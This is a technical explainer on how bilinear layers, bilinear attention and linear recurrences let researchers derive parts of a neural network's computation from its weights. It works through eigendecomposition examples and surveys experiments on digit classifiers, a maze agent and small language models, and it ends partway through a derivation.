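# Bilinear and linear-recurrent architectures as routes to analyzable model computation

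## Linear, bilinear and recurrent computation in a language model

Bilinear and linear-recurrent architectures are neural network designs that use simpler mathematics than usual in some of the steps that combine information. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. For most networks, nobody can work out from the weights what the calculation does. If enough of the steps are linear or bilinear, we can work out part of it from the weights using algebra.

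Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behavior, mostly works by running a model on many inputs, recording the values it computes internally and looking for patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the resulting explanations are often incomplete and take a great deal of work to produce for large models, and that an intervention that succeeds in one setting may fail in another. A description derived from the weights instead could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried, which is the main reason people who work on AI safety are interested in bilinear and linear-recurrent designs.

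### One transformer block

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks. After the last block, a matrix turns each vector into a score for every possible next token.

Researchers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

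h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

After many blocks, the residual stream is the original token vector plus what each part of the model has added to it. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can separate the contributions.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head computes a score for each position so far by taking the dot product of the current position's query with that position's key. The softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total, giving positive weights that sum to one. For example, two scores of 0 and 1 become weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result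 to the stream.

The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Apart from constant terms, it computes W₂σ(W₁h). The matrix W₁ maps the vector h to one with several times as many entries, the fixed function σ acts on each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. The original transformer used the ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later models such as Llama 3 use a gated version, SwiGLU, which makes two projections of the input, applies a smooth function similar to the ReLU to one of them, and multiplies the two entry by entry.

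Before either part reads the stream, a normalization step divides the vector by a measure of its spread. This divisor depends on the vector, but the rest of normalization is a fixed operation that an analyst can fold into the neighboring matrices. A block therefore consists of matrix multiplications and additions, except for the softmax, the function σ and this division.

### Why a ReLU stops the multiplication

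A linear map multiplies its input by a matrix, f(x) = Mx. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 2x₂, x₂). A linear map sends a sum of inputs to the sum of their outputs, so an analyst can study each part of an input alone and add up the effects. Applying M₁ and then M₂ is the same as applying the single matrix M₂M₁. A hundred linear layers therefore reduce to one matrix, which makes them easy to analyze, but they can't compute anything that a single linear layer couldn't.

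Now take a feed-forward layer with two neurons, a neuron being one entry of the stretched vector. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes x₁ − x₂, and the output adds them. Without a nonlinearity the weights multiply through and the layer computes 2x₁. With a ReLU on each neuron, the answer depends on which neurons are positive:

| Positive neurons | The layer computes | Example input | Output |
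|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2x₁ | (3, 1) | 6 |
| only x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 3) | 4 |
| only x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −3) | 4 |
| neither | 0 | (−3, 1) | 0 |

One can still write the layer as a product, W₂D(x)W₁, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. But D(x) changes with the input, so there is no single matrix to multiply into the next layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) describes whole ReLU networks in this way. The neurons divide the input space into regions, each with its own matrix (plus a constant). The map within each region is simple, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so there are far too many to analyze one by one.

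### Bilinear maps and tensors

A bilinear map takes two vectors and is linear in each of them while the other stays fixed: f(x, y) = xᵀBy, which is the sum of Bᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ over all pairs i, j. A bilinear layer puts the same vector in both places. It computes two projections of its input and multiplies them entry by entry,

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ stands for the entrywise product. This is SwiGLU without the bending, and an output matrix usually follows it.

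With the two projections from the ReLU example, the layer computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂² for every input. The matrix B for this output has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Because the same x multiplies B on both sides, the off-diagonal entries cancel, and the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) gives the same result. This symmetric matrix is the interaction matrix of the output, and its entries give the weight of each pair of input coordinates. Here x₁ paired with itself has weight +1, x₂ paired with itself has weight −1, and the mixed pair has weight 0. The layer is not linear, since doubling the input quadruples the output.

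A layer with many outputs has many interaction matrices. Stacked up, they form a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices where a matrix has two:

g(x)ᵢ = Σⱼₖ Bᵢⱼₖ xⱼxₖ, with Bᵢⱼₖ = WᵢⱼVᵢₖ.

Suppose the example layer has a second output, x₁x₂. That output's interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. The tensor is then 2 × 2 × 2, and its eight numbers describe the layer completely. For the input (3, 1), both the tensor and the layer give (8, 3). Symmetric matrices can also be split into independent directions by eigendecomposition, which is the main tool for interpreting trained layers of this kind.

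### Linear recurrences

The other family of designs replaces attention. A softmax head compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so its work grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it once per token. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, give the general form of an update that is linear in the state. With s for the state and x for the current input, it reads

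sₜ = A(xₜ)sₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

The transition matrix A transforms the existing state, and b adds the current token's contribution. For example, suppose the state starts at zero, a fixed A halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and b writes the input into both. The inputs 4, 0, 2 then produce the states (4, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The first coordinate holds a fading memory of the inputs, and the second holds their running total. For any fixed A and a zero starting state, the state at step t is the sum of Aᵗ⁻ʳb(xᵣ) over the tokens read so far, so each token's contribution is explicit.

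When A depends on the token, the power of A becomes an ordered product of all the transitions since token r. Tokens can then act as instructions. For example, suppose one token swaps the two coordinates and another sets the first to zero. Starting from (5, 7), swapping and then clearing gives (0, 5), while clearing and then swapping gives (7, 0). Diagonal transition matrices cannot produce this difference because they commute, meaning their product is the same in any order. Elsayed and colleagues note that selective state-space models, such as the language model architecture Mamba, still use diagonal transitions because they take little compute and are easy to keep stable. Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, has the same form with a matrix as its state (*FG²-GDN*, 2026).

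Here, "linear" means that the update is linear in the state. A and b may still depend nonlinearly on the token, and the layers around the recurrence usually add other nonlinear steps.

### Storage and processing

Much interpretability work already relies on another kind of linearity, in how models store information. On this view, each feature, a property of the text such as its language or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, has its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) states that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from feature strengths to the vector is linear.

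A model can store features linearly and still need nonlinear computation to process them. Suppose a model stores two features along two axes, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the next layer must output 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. No linear map can do this, because a linear map that gives 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also give 0 for their sum, (1, 1). A ReLU layer can compute the output as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and a bilinear layer can compute it as x₁x₂.

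The effect also appears in trained networks. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations of one layer in an image classifier processing a picture of a cougar. This changed the network's label to cheetah, even though the activation vector still pointed in the same direction. If direction carried the meaning and all later processing were linear, scaling could only have changed the classifier's confidence.

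Language models don't always store information linearly, either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak claim has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and the result can depend on how the researcher defines the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while readouts for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

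Models may also store more features than the vector has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap and interfere with one another, and the threshold of a ReLU helps by cutting off small amounts of interference. A bilinear layer has no threshold, so replacing a ReLU layer with a bilinear one removes this filtering, which the network may have been using.

### From attention-only transformers to bilinear layers

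Analyzing transformers by multiplying their matrices goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They removed the feed-forward layers, ignored normalization and studied models with at most two attention layers. Once the attention weights are fixed, the rest of such a model's computation is matrix multiplication. An analyst can therefore multiply a head's matrices together to relate tokens directly to tokens. One product gives the pre-softmax attention score between any two tokens in the vocabulary, and another gives the effect that attending to a token has on every possible next token.

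A one-layer model is a sum of two kinds of statistics: which token tends to follow which, and patterns of the form "A … B C", where an earlier A makes C more likely after B. Because a head stores where to attend separately from what to output, a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors were common and visible in the weight matrices. Two-layer models contain induction heads, which can be found with the same method. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

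The method did not work on feed-forward layers, for the reason shown in the two-neuron example. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than a third of a normal model.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed closing this gap by changing the layer. The note writes both a ReLU layer and a bilinear layer as a linear map whose outputs are multiplied by a "modifier vector" m(x). For a ReLU layer, m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on, and the only general way to get it is to run the layer, which makes the explanation circular. For a bilinear layer, m(x) is Wx, so features interact only in pairs. If the input is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are feature directions and a₁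 and a₂ are their strengths, the output is a sum of terms for d₁ with itself, d₂ with itself and d₁ with d₂. With more features, the output is still a sum of such pairwise terms.

Sharkey then wrote out a complete one-layer transformer with attention and a bilinear layer. The feed-forward part splits into four groups of terms according to whether each of the layer's two inputs comes directly from the token or through an attention head. Those terms still contain the softmax, and the expression omits normalization. The note contained no experiments. Sharkey hoped more broadly that people could understand a huge number of features by understanding how a layer builds them from a few simpler ones, but described this as speculative.

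Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied the proposal to trained models in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also replaces the softmax. It combines bilinear layers with attention whose weights are the product of two plain dot-product scores, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree five in its input.

### Exact, general, understandable

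Claims to have derived a model's computation from its weights can differ in three easily confused ways: whether the description is exact or approximate, whether it holds for all inputs or only for a given one, and whether a person can understand it.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how much the first two can differ. Golden took ordinary models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and froze every nonlinear quantity (the softmax weights, the nonlinear half of each gate, the normalizing divisor) at the value it takes for one particular text. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output vector for that text with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision, which is exact for most purposes. But they fail even for nearby inputs and must be recomputed for each new text. In the two-neuron example, this amounts to running the layer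 on (3, 1) and reporting that it computes 2x₁.

*TensorLens* (2026) likewise rewrites an entire transformer as one large tensor that depends on the input. A bilinear layer's tensor is the same for every input, so the layer can be analyzed from its weights alone. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast. Linear recurrences with token-dependent transitions fall in between, because the rule for building the matrix product is the same for every text but the product itself differs.

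A description can be exact and general and still be unreadable. Elhage and colleagues concluded that no algorithmic mystery was left in their one-layer models, which they understood in the sense that one understands a giant linear regression. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single multiplied-out matrix has some 2.5 billion entries. A bilinear layer as wide as the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3,072 dimensions, would have a tensor with 29 billion entries. To make such a description readable, researchers usually keep the largest components and drop the rest. The result is an approximation, and someone has to measure its error. The remaining components may also not match any human idea, since a network can use concepts for which people have no natural description, as Barez and colleagues point out.

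## Single bilinear layers read from their weights

A trained bilinear layer has hundreds or thousands of outputs, each with its own interaction matrix, and that is too many matrices to read entry by entry. Pearce and colleagues analyze one output direction at a time, such as the one that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5, and find the input directions that raise or lower the output along it. This takes only linear algebra on the weights, without running the model.

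### From weights to a sum of squares

Each neuron in the layer computes (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are the neuron's rows in the weight matrices W and V. In matrix form this is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, where wvᵀ has wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j.

The layer's output along a chosen direction u is a weighted sum of its neurons, so the matrix for u is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices:

M = Σₐ cₐ wₐvₐᵀ

Here cₐ is the amount that neuron a adds to direction u, which the analyst reads from u and the layer's output matrix.

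Like any square matrix, M is the sum of a symmetric part, Q = ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, A = ½(M − Mᵀ). The antisymmetric part satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. It must therefore be zero for every x, so A never affects the output and the analyst can drop it. The symmetric part, Q, is the interaction matrix for u.

Dropping A also removes an ambiguity. Swapping w and v, or doubling w and halving v, changes the weights but not the layer's behavior or Q. Two different symmetric matrices always give different outputs for some input, so layers that compute the same function have the same Q, even if training found different weights.

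The last step is the eigendecomposition. Every real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions that it only stretches or flips. With eᵢ for these eigenvectors, scaled to length one, and λᵢ for their eigenvalues,

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ, and therefore xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)².

The output along u is a sum of the input's squared projections onto the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. There are no mixed terms, so no eigenvector's contribution depends on another's. Positive eigenvalues raise the output and negative ones lower it. Because of the square, x and −x have the same effect. A term is large when the input overlaps mainly with the eigenvector's positive entries or mainly with its negative entries, and near zero when it overlaps equally with both.

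If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the analyst can keep those and drop the others. No matrix of the same rank is closer to Q than the resulting matrix. For any input x, the error is at most the size of the largest dropped eigenvalue times the squared length of x. If that eigenvalue is 0.01, the approximation is off by at most 0.01 for every input of length one, including untested ones. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind could support safety guarantees.

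A bilinear layer can still be read from its weights when it has biases or when its input is normalized. If the layer adds biases (constants) to its projections, the analyst appends a 1 to the input x, and the extra row and column of the matrix hold the linear and constant terms. If normalization divides x by a number r, the output of a layer without biases shrinks by a factor of r², so the relative sizes of its terms stay the same.

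### The product of two inputs

The smallest useful example is a layer that computes y = x₁x₂. It needs only one neuron, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The neuron's matrix M has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its symmetric part Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0).

Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue +½. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1)/√2 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −½. The output is therefore

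y = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

| Input | Term for (1, 1)/√2 | Term for (1, −1)/√2 | Sum | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | +¼ | −¼ | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If x₁ and x₂ are features that are either present (1) or absent (0), the layer computes a logical AND. When only one feature is present, the two terms are equal in size and cancel. When both are present, only the positive term remains.

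The eigenvectors, though, correspond to the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂ rather than to x₁ and x₂ themselves. An analyst who had the eigenvectors but didn't know that x₁ and x₂ were the meaningful quantities would not easily recognize an AND.

The interaction matrix of a single neuron has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|). An output whose interaction matrix has more than two must therefore combine several neurons.

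### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digit images. Their classifier had a linear input map, one bilinear layer and a linear readout that scored each digit. This setup is convenient because both ends of the network are easy to interpret. The readout weights give an output direction for each digit, and the input map can be used to display each eigenvector as an image.

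Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were large. Viewed as images, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues showed the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in two positions, and the next two showed its lower part. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to interpret but mostly showed signs of some other digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a similar classifier for images of clothing, the eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

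The top eigenvectors were also stable across training runs. When Pearce and colleagues retrained the same model from different random starting weights, corresponding top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the model's size (1 would mean identical directions). *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), which presents the first version of the method, reports that the classifier lost less than 1% of accuracy with only ten eigenvectors per digit.

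Adding random noise to the training images made the strokes in the eigenvectors cleaner and easier to read. Without noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on rarely used pixels near the edge of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. Moderate noise also raised test accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%, but the strongest noise lowered it to 97.2%.

An analyst has to interpret a layer's eigenvectors together, because a label that fits one of them may not describe what the layer does, even when that eigenvector forms a clear picture. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 usually lacks, so Pearce and colleagues expected the two terms to cancel. The terms in the product example also cancel for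 the input (1, 0).

One of two experiments that went beyond looking at pictures used a puzzle from a public interpretability challenge. In the puzzle, a network labels digit images "true" or "false" by a hidden rule that the solver has to find. The label was "true" if the image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's photographic negative. Earlier solvers had combined several methods and needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was far larger than the others, and its eigenvector showed the target picture.

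They recovered the rule from the weights alone, but the puzzle suited the method unusually well. Once the average brightness is removed, a picture and its negative point in roughly opposite directions. Testing whether an input resembles either one is therefore almost the same as testing whether its squared projection onto that direction is large, which a single eigenvector can express. The method could not have solved the original puzzle, because that network was not bilinear.

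In the other experiment, Pearce and colleagues built patterns that make the classifier fail when added to an image. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one for the digit 3 directly would raise several digits' scores at once. To avoid this, they computed a pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set of ten. The resulting pattern doesn't look like a 3, but adding such patterns lowered accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled, and it caused more images to be classified as a 3. For a model trained without noise, a pattern confined to the rarely used edge pixels also worked. These results are stronger evidence than the pictures because they confirm predictions about the network's behavior made from its weights alone.

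### A maze-solving agent

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) describes applying the method to a simulated mouse that learns by trial and reward to find cheese in a maze it sees as an image. The mouse's network uses convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image and write the results to many parallel channels. The researchers replaced each convolution and its ReLU with the product of two convolutions, and the mouse learned about as well as before.

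The same algebra applies with small changes. The input is now a small patch of the image across all channels, and the output direction is a combination of output channels. The eigenvectors become filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. The output at each position is again a sum of squared filter responses, each multiplied by its eigenvalue.

A convolution deep in the network has no obvious output direction to analyze, so they derived one from data. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the agent's activations for 2,000 mazes with cheese at one square and 2,000 without. The probe detected the cheese almost perfectly at most of the layers they examined. They then extracted the combination of channels that had the most influence on the probe and used it as the output direction for decomposing the preceding bilinear convolution.

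The top positive eigenfilter responded to many patterns in the maze but most strongly at the cheese. The top negative eigenfilter responded to the other patterns and subtracted them, leaving the response to the cheese. As with the digit 1, detection required both filters. The analysis covers only part of what the probe uses, since the chosen combination accounted for only 30% of the variation in the probe's weights and reaching 90% took 16 combinations.

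Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenfilters and counted how many steps the agent needed. Keeping the top two per channel in every convolution did not affect performance, because this removes nothing. Each channel is the product of two convolutions, so like a single neuron it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. With one per channel, the agent still solved mazes but made some wrong moves. The result for the final fully connected layer is more informative. Each action had many sizable eigenvalues there, yet keeping only the top eigenvector per action still left the agent with a success rate near 100%.

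The paper also reports that the eigenvectors were very difficult to interpret without any data, and that looking at the images that activated them most strongly usually didn't help. Edges and strokes are easy to recognize in a picture of a digit, but a filter over dozens of internal channels can't be viewed as a picture.

### Reading words in a one-layer model

The inputs and outputs of a language model are also readable, since they are tokens. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear layer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left out normalization so that they could follow the weights from the input tokens to the output scores.

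Some of the model's knowledge could be read directly from its weights, which linked "girl" to preceding words such as "little" and "young" and to following words such as "named" and "who". For one attention head, Pearce and colleagues listed the strongest interactions that raise the score of a quotation mark. In 99 of the top 100, the head had attended to a verb of speaking and the current token was a comma or colon, as in "she said," before a quotation. These are the "A … B C" patterns that Elhage and colleagues found in attention-only models, but here they also include the feed-forward layer. The softmax still determines which earlier token the head attends to.

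The eigenvectors were less clear. When Pearce and colleagues decomposed the output for "swim", the top ones responded to grammar that suits any verb. They had to subtract the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", to find eigenvectors specific to swimming. One positive eigenvector then responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one to water unsuitable for swimming, such as rain and puddles. But the top positive eigenvector still mixed the phrase "love to", which suits any verb, with putting on clothes, which suits "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues computed the eigenvectors from the weights but interpreted them by looking at the text that activated each one most.

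### The "not good" circuit

In a deeper model, a middle layer writes to the residual stream for later layers to use, and its output directions no longer correspond to words. Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers in a six-layer TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them, here 30. Researchers treat these directions as candidate features and label them by the text in which they are active.

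Once the features are known, we can rewrite the interaction matrix Q in terms of them. If two input features have directions d₁ and d₂, the strength of their interaction is d₁ᵀQd₂. Computing this for every pair gives a table of how input features jointly affect an output feature, though the table leaves out the autoencoder's threshold and any features the autoencoder missed.

One output feature in the fourth layer, which Pearce and colleagues call the not-good feature, was active on words such as "not" and "never" and raised the scores of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice". Its strongest interactions were between input features for negation and input features that raise the scores of negative words such as "sad". Interactions within each kind were weak, so the output feature needs both kinds of input. When the story so far makes a negative word likely and the current token is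 "not", the layer switches the prediction to a positive word.

This is the product x₁x₂ again, with negative sentiment as x₁ and negation as x₂. The interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which are nearly equal and opposite, like the ½ and −½ of x₁x₂. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the terms cancel, as they do for the input (1, 0). Adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive eigenvector.

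These two eigenvectors only partly predict the feature's activation. When Pearce and colleagues computed the activation from them alone, its correlation with the true value was 0.66, or 0.76 when they counted only the inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variance, so more than half of the variation comes from the many smaller terms in the full sum, and nobody has described what those terms do.

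As in the product example, the eigenvectors were mixtures, in this case of sentiment and negation, and did not reveal the AND by themselves. Identifying what was in the mixtures required the autoencoder's input features. Pearce and colleagues state that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that such circuits exist but not how common they are.

### Two eigenvectors per feature

To see whether other features are this simple, Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for many output features in the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. Approximations using a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's true activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

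These figures include only the inputs on which the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues left out the others because noise dominates them and the correlations there are lower. The test therefore doesn't measure whether an approximation wrongly responds when the feature is inactive. Determining when a feature is active, and not just how strongly, would require both kinds of input.

The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. For one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured how well two eigenvectors approximated each autoencoder's features.

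| Training time (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The mean correlation more than tripled across the five cases, although the language model's weights stayed the same and only the output directions changed. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality hardly changed. Reconstruction error fell from 0.17 to 0.15, and the loss recovered, which measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, rose from 0.60 to 0.66. An analyst who checked only those two measures could not have distinguished the first autoencoder from one much better suited to this purpose.

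Longer training may find directions that are closer to the ones the layer really computes and that have simple formulas. The steady improvement fits this optimistic interpretation, and the correlation was still rising when the experiment ended. But the evidence comes from one layer of one model, and it means that whether the layer is low rank depends on the set of directions as well as the layer.

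### How much comes from the weights alone

The claim that a model can be analyzed from its weights alone holds up well for the digit classifier. The output directions, eigenvectors and pictures all came from the weights, as did the patterns that made the network misclassify images. The claim also holds for the word pairs and quotation patterns in the one-layer language model. In the deeper language models, the formula connecting inputs to outputs still came from the weights, but the features that made it readable came from autoencoders trained on about 150 million tokens of text.

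Sharkey anticipated this in the original proposal. A linear map has no preferred set of directions, so any choice is "somewhat arbitrary". Sharkey suggested that directions based on the data might be better than ones taken from the weights.

The dependence on data weakens the main argument for the approach, which is that it could cover inputs nobody has tried. The interaction between two features is the same for every input. But if an unusual input relies on a direction the autoencoder never learned, the table of interactions has no entry for it. The full matrix Q would still give the right output, but it would not explain that output.

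The analyst can also find output directions from the weights instead of choosing them. The analyst flattens the layer's tensor into a matrix, with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then uses a singular value decomposition to find the output directions with the largest weights. Pearce and colleagues tried this on the digit classifier. The most important direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe. The researchers did not report a similar analysis of a language model.

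The evidence also comes from a small group of people. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* finds only three substantive works that use tensor methods for interpretability, and Alice Rigg is an author of both the Pearce papers and the maze study. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), an independent group, tested bilinear layers on problems whose correct internal structure is known, such as addition modulo 97. Their paper, *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, reports that bilinear networks recovered this structure and networks with ReLU-type functions did not.

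Nema and colleagues also offer an explanation. Suppose training moves an interaction matrix toward a target made of several perpendicular components. Let cᵢ be the current strength of component i and sᵢ its target strength. Under idealized training that starts from small weights, they derive

dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the layer's two weight matrices already use that component. No other component appears in the equation, so each one approaches its target separately, and an editor could remove one by setting its target to zero without disturbing the rest. The derivation covers only perpendicular components, and Nema and colleagues do not propose bilinear layers as a general replacement for other kinds.

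The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are always perpendicular, or can be chosen to be, but a model's features need not be. In superposition they can't all be perpendicular, because there are more features than dimensions. Suppose an output is the sum of two squared features, (d₁·x)² + (d₂·x)², with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. The interaction matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), the directions of d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂. The decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector is a feature. The matrix alone isn't enough to identify the features, because other pairs of directions give the same matrix.

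Squaring also makes eigenvectors harder to interpret, because a single eigenvector can represent one concept in its positive entries and another in its negative entries. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 combined 1s with two different slants. Pearce and colleagues expected more of this mixing in language models, where any one input uses only a small part of what the model has learned. They suggested combining eigenvectors with methods that learn features from data.

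In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) take up this suggestion by making the autoencoder bilinear. Each feature is a weighted sum of squared projections, the same form as a bilinear layer's output, but the directions come from a shared list and need not be perpendicular. The method works on the activations of ordinary models. In Qwen 3.5, one feature was active on years, and another was positive on "for example" and "for instance" and negative on "for" in other contexts.

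This relaxes the restriction but moves further from the original aim, because the features are learned from activations and describe how a model stores information, without showing how a layer computes it. The choice of directions also remains open. Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with different constraints on the shape of a feature, and the autoencoders all recovered the same subspace of the input but divided it into different features.

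## Transformers with bilinear attention

The language models that Pearce and colleagues studied had bilinear feed-forward layers but still used softmax attention. Riggs (2026) removes the softmax as well in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Combining this softmax-free attention with bilinear feed-forward layers gives a bilinear transformer, which consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. In a test with models of about 500 million parameters, the change reduced performance only slightly.

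### Two scores and no softmax

Each head in a bilinear attention layer has two sets of query and key matrices. For the current token and an earlier token r, the head computes two ordinary dot-product scores and multiplies them. The product is the attention weight, and the head uses it to sum the values as usual:

output = Σᵣ (q₁·k₁ᵣ)(q₂·k₂ᵣ)vᵣ

The sum runs over the tokens read so far. Each term contains two queries, two keys and a value, all linear in the residual stream, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five.

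An even simpler design would compute one score and square it, but its attention weights could never be negative. Training two separate sets of matrices is more flexible, and it added about 10% to the parameter count of Riggs's models.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that a softmax head can't lower all its weights at once, even where no token deserves much attention, because they must sum to one. If a head attends over only two tokens and both have a score of 0, softmax gives each a weight of ½, while a bilinear head gives each a weight of 0. A bilinear head can also give a token a negative weight when one of the two scores is negative, which subtracts that token's value.

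For an analyst, the more important difference is that bilinear attention has no denominator. Each weight depends only on the vectors and positions of the two tokens involved, whereas a softmax weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Position usually enters through rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The relative rotation is a fixed matrix for any given distance between two tokens, so the layer is still a polynomial.

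In a model with one bilinear attention layer and no normalization, when the current token is B, an earlier token A changes the logit of a possible next token C by the product of three numbers: the two attention scores between B and A, and the effect of A's value on C. For any given distance between A and B, an analyst can compute all three from the model's parameters, and the product is the same in every text. Elhage and colleagues could compute the attention scores of their softmax models in the same way, but they needed the rest of the text to convert a score into an attention weight.

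### Turning two dot products into one

The product of two dot products is itself a dot product between longer vectors. Multiplying out the sums gives

(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = Σᵢ q₁ᵢk₁ᵢ × Σⱼ q₂ⱼk₂ⱼ = Σᵢⱼ (q₁ᵢq₂ⱼ)(k₁ᵢk₂ⱼ).

Write q₁⊗q₂ for the list of all products of an entry of q₁ with an entry of q₂, and k₁⊗k₂ for the same list made from the keys. Then

(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁⊗q₂)·(k₁⊗k₂).

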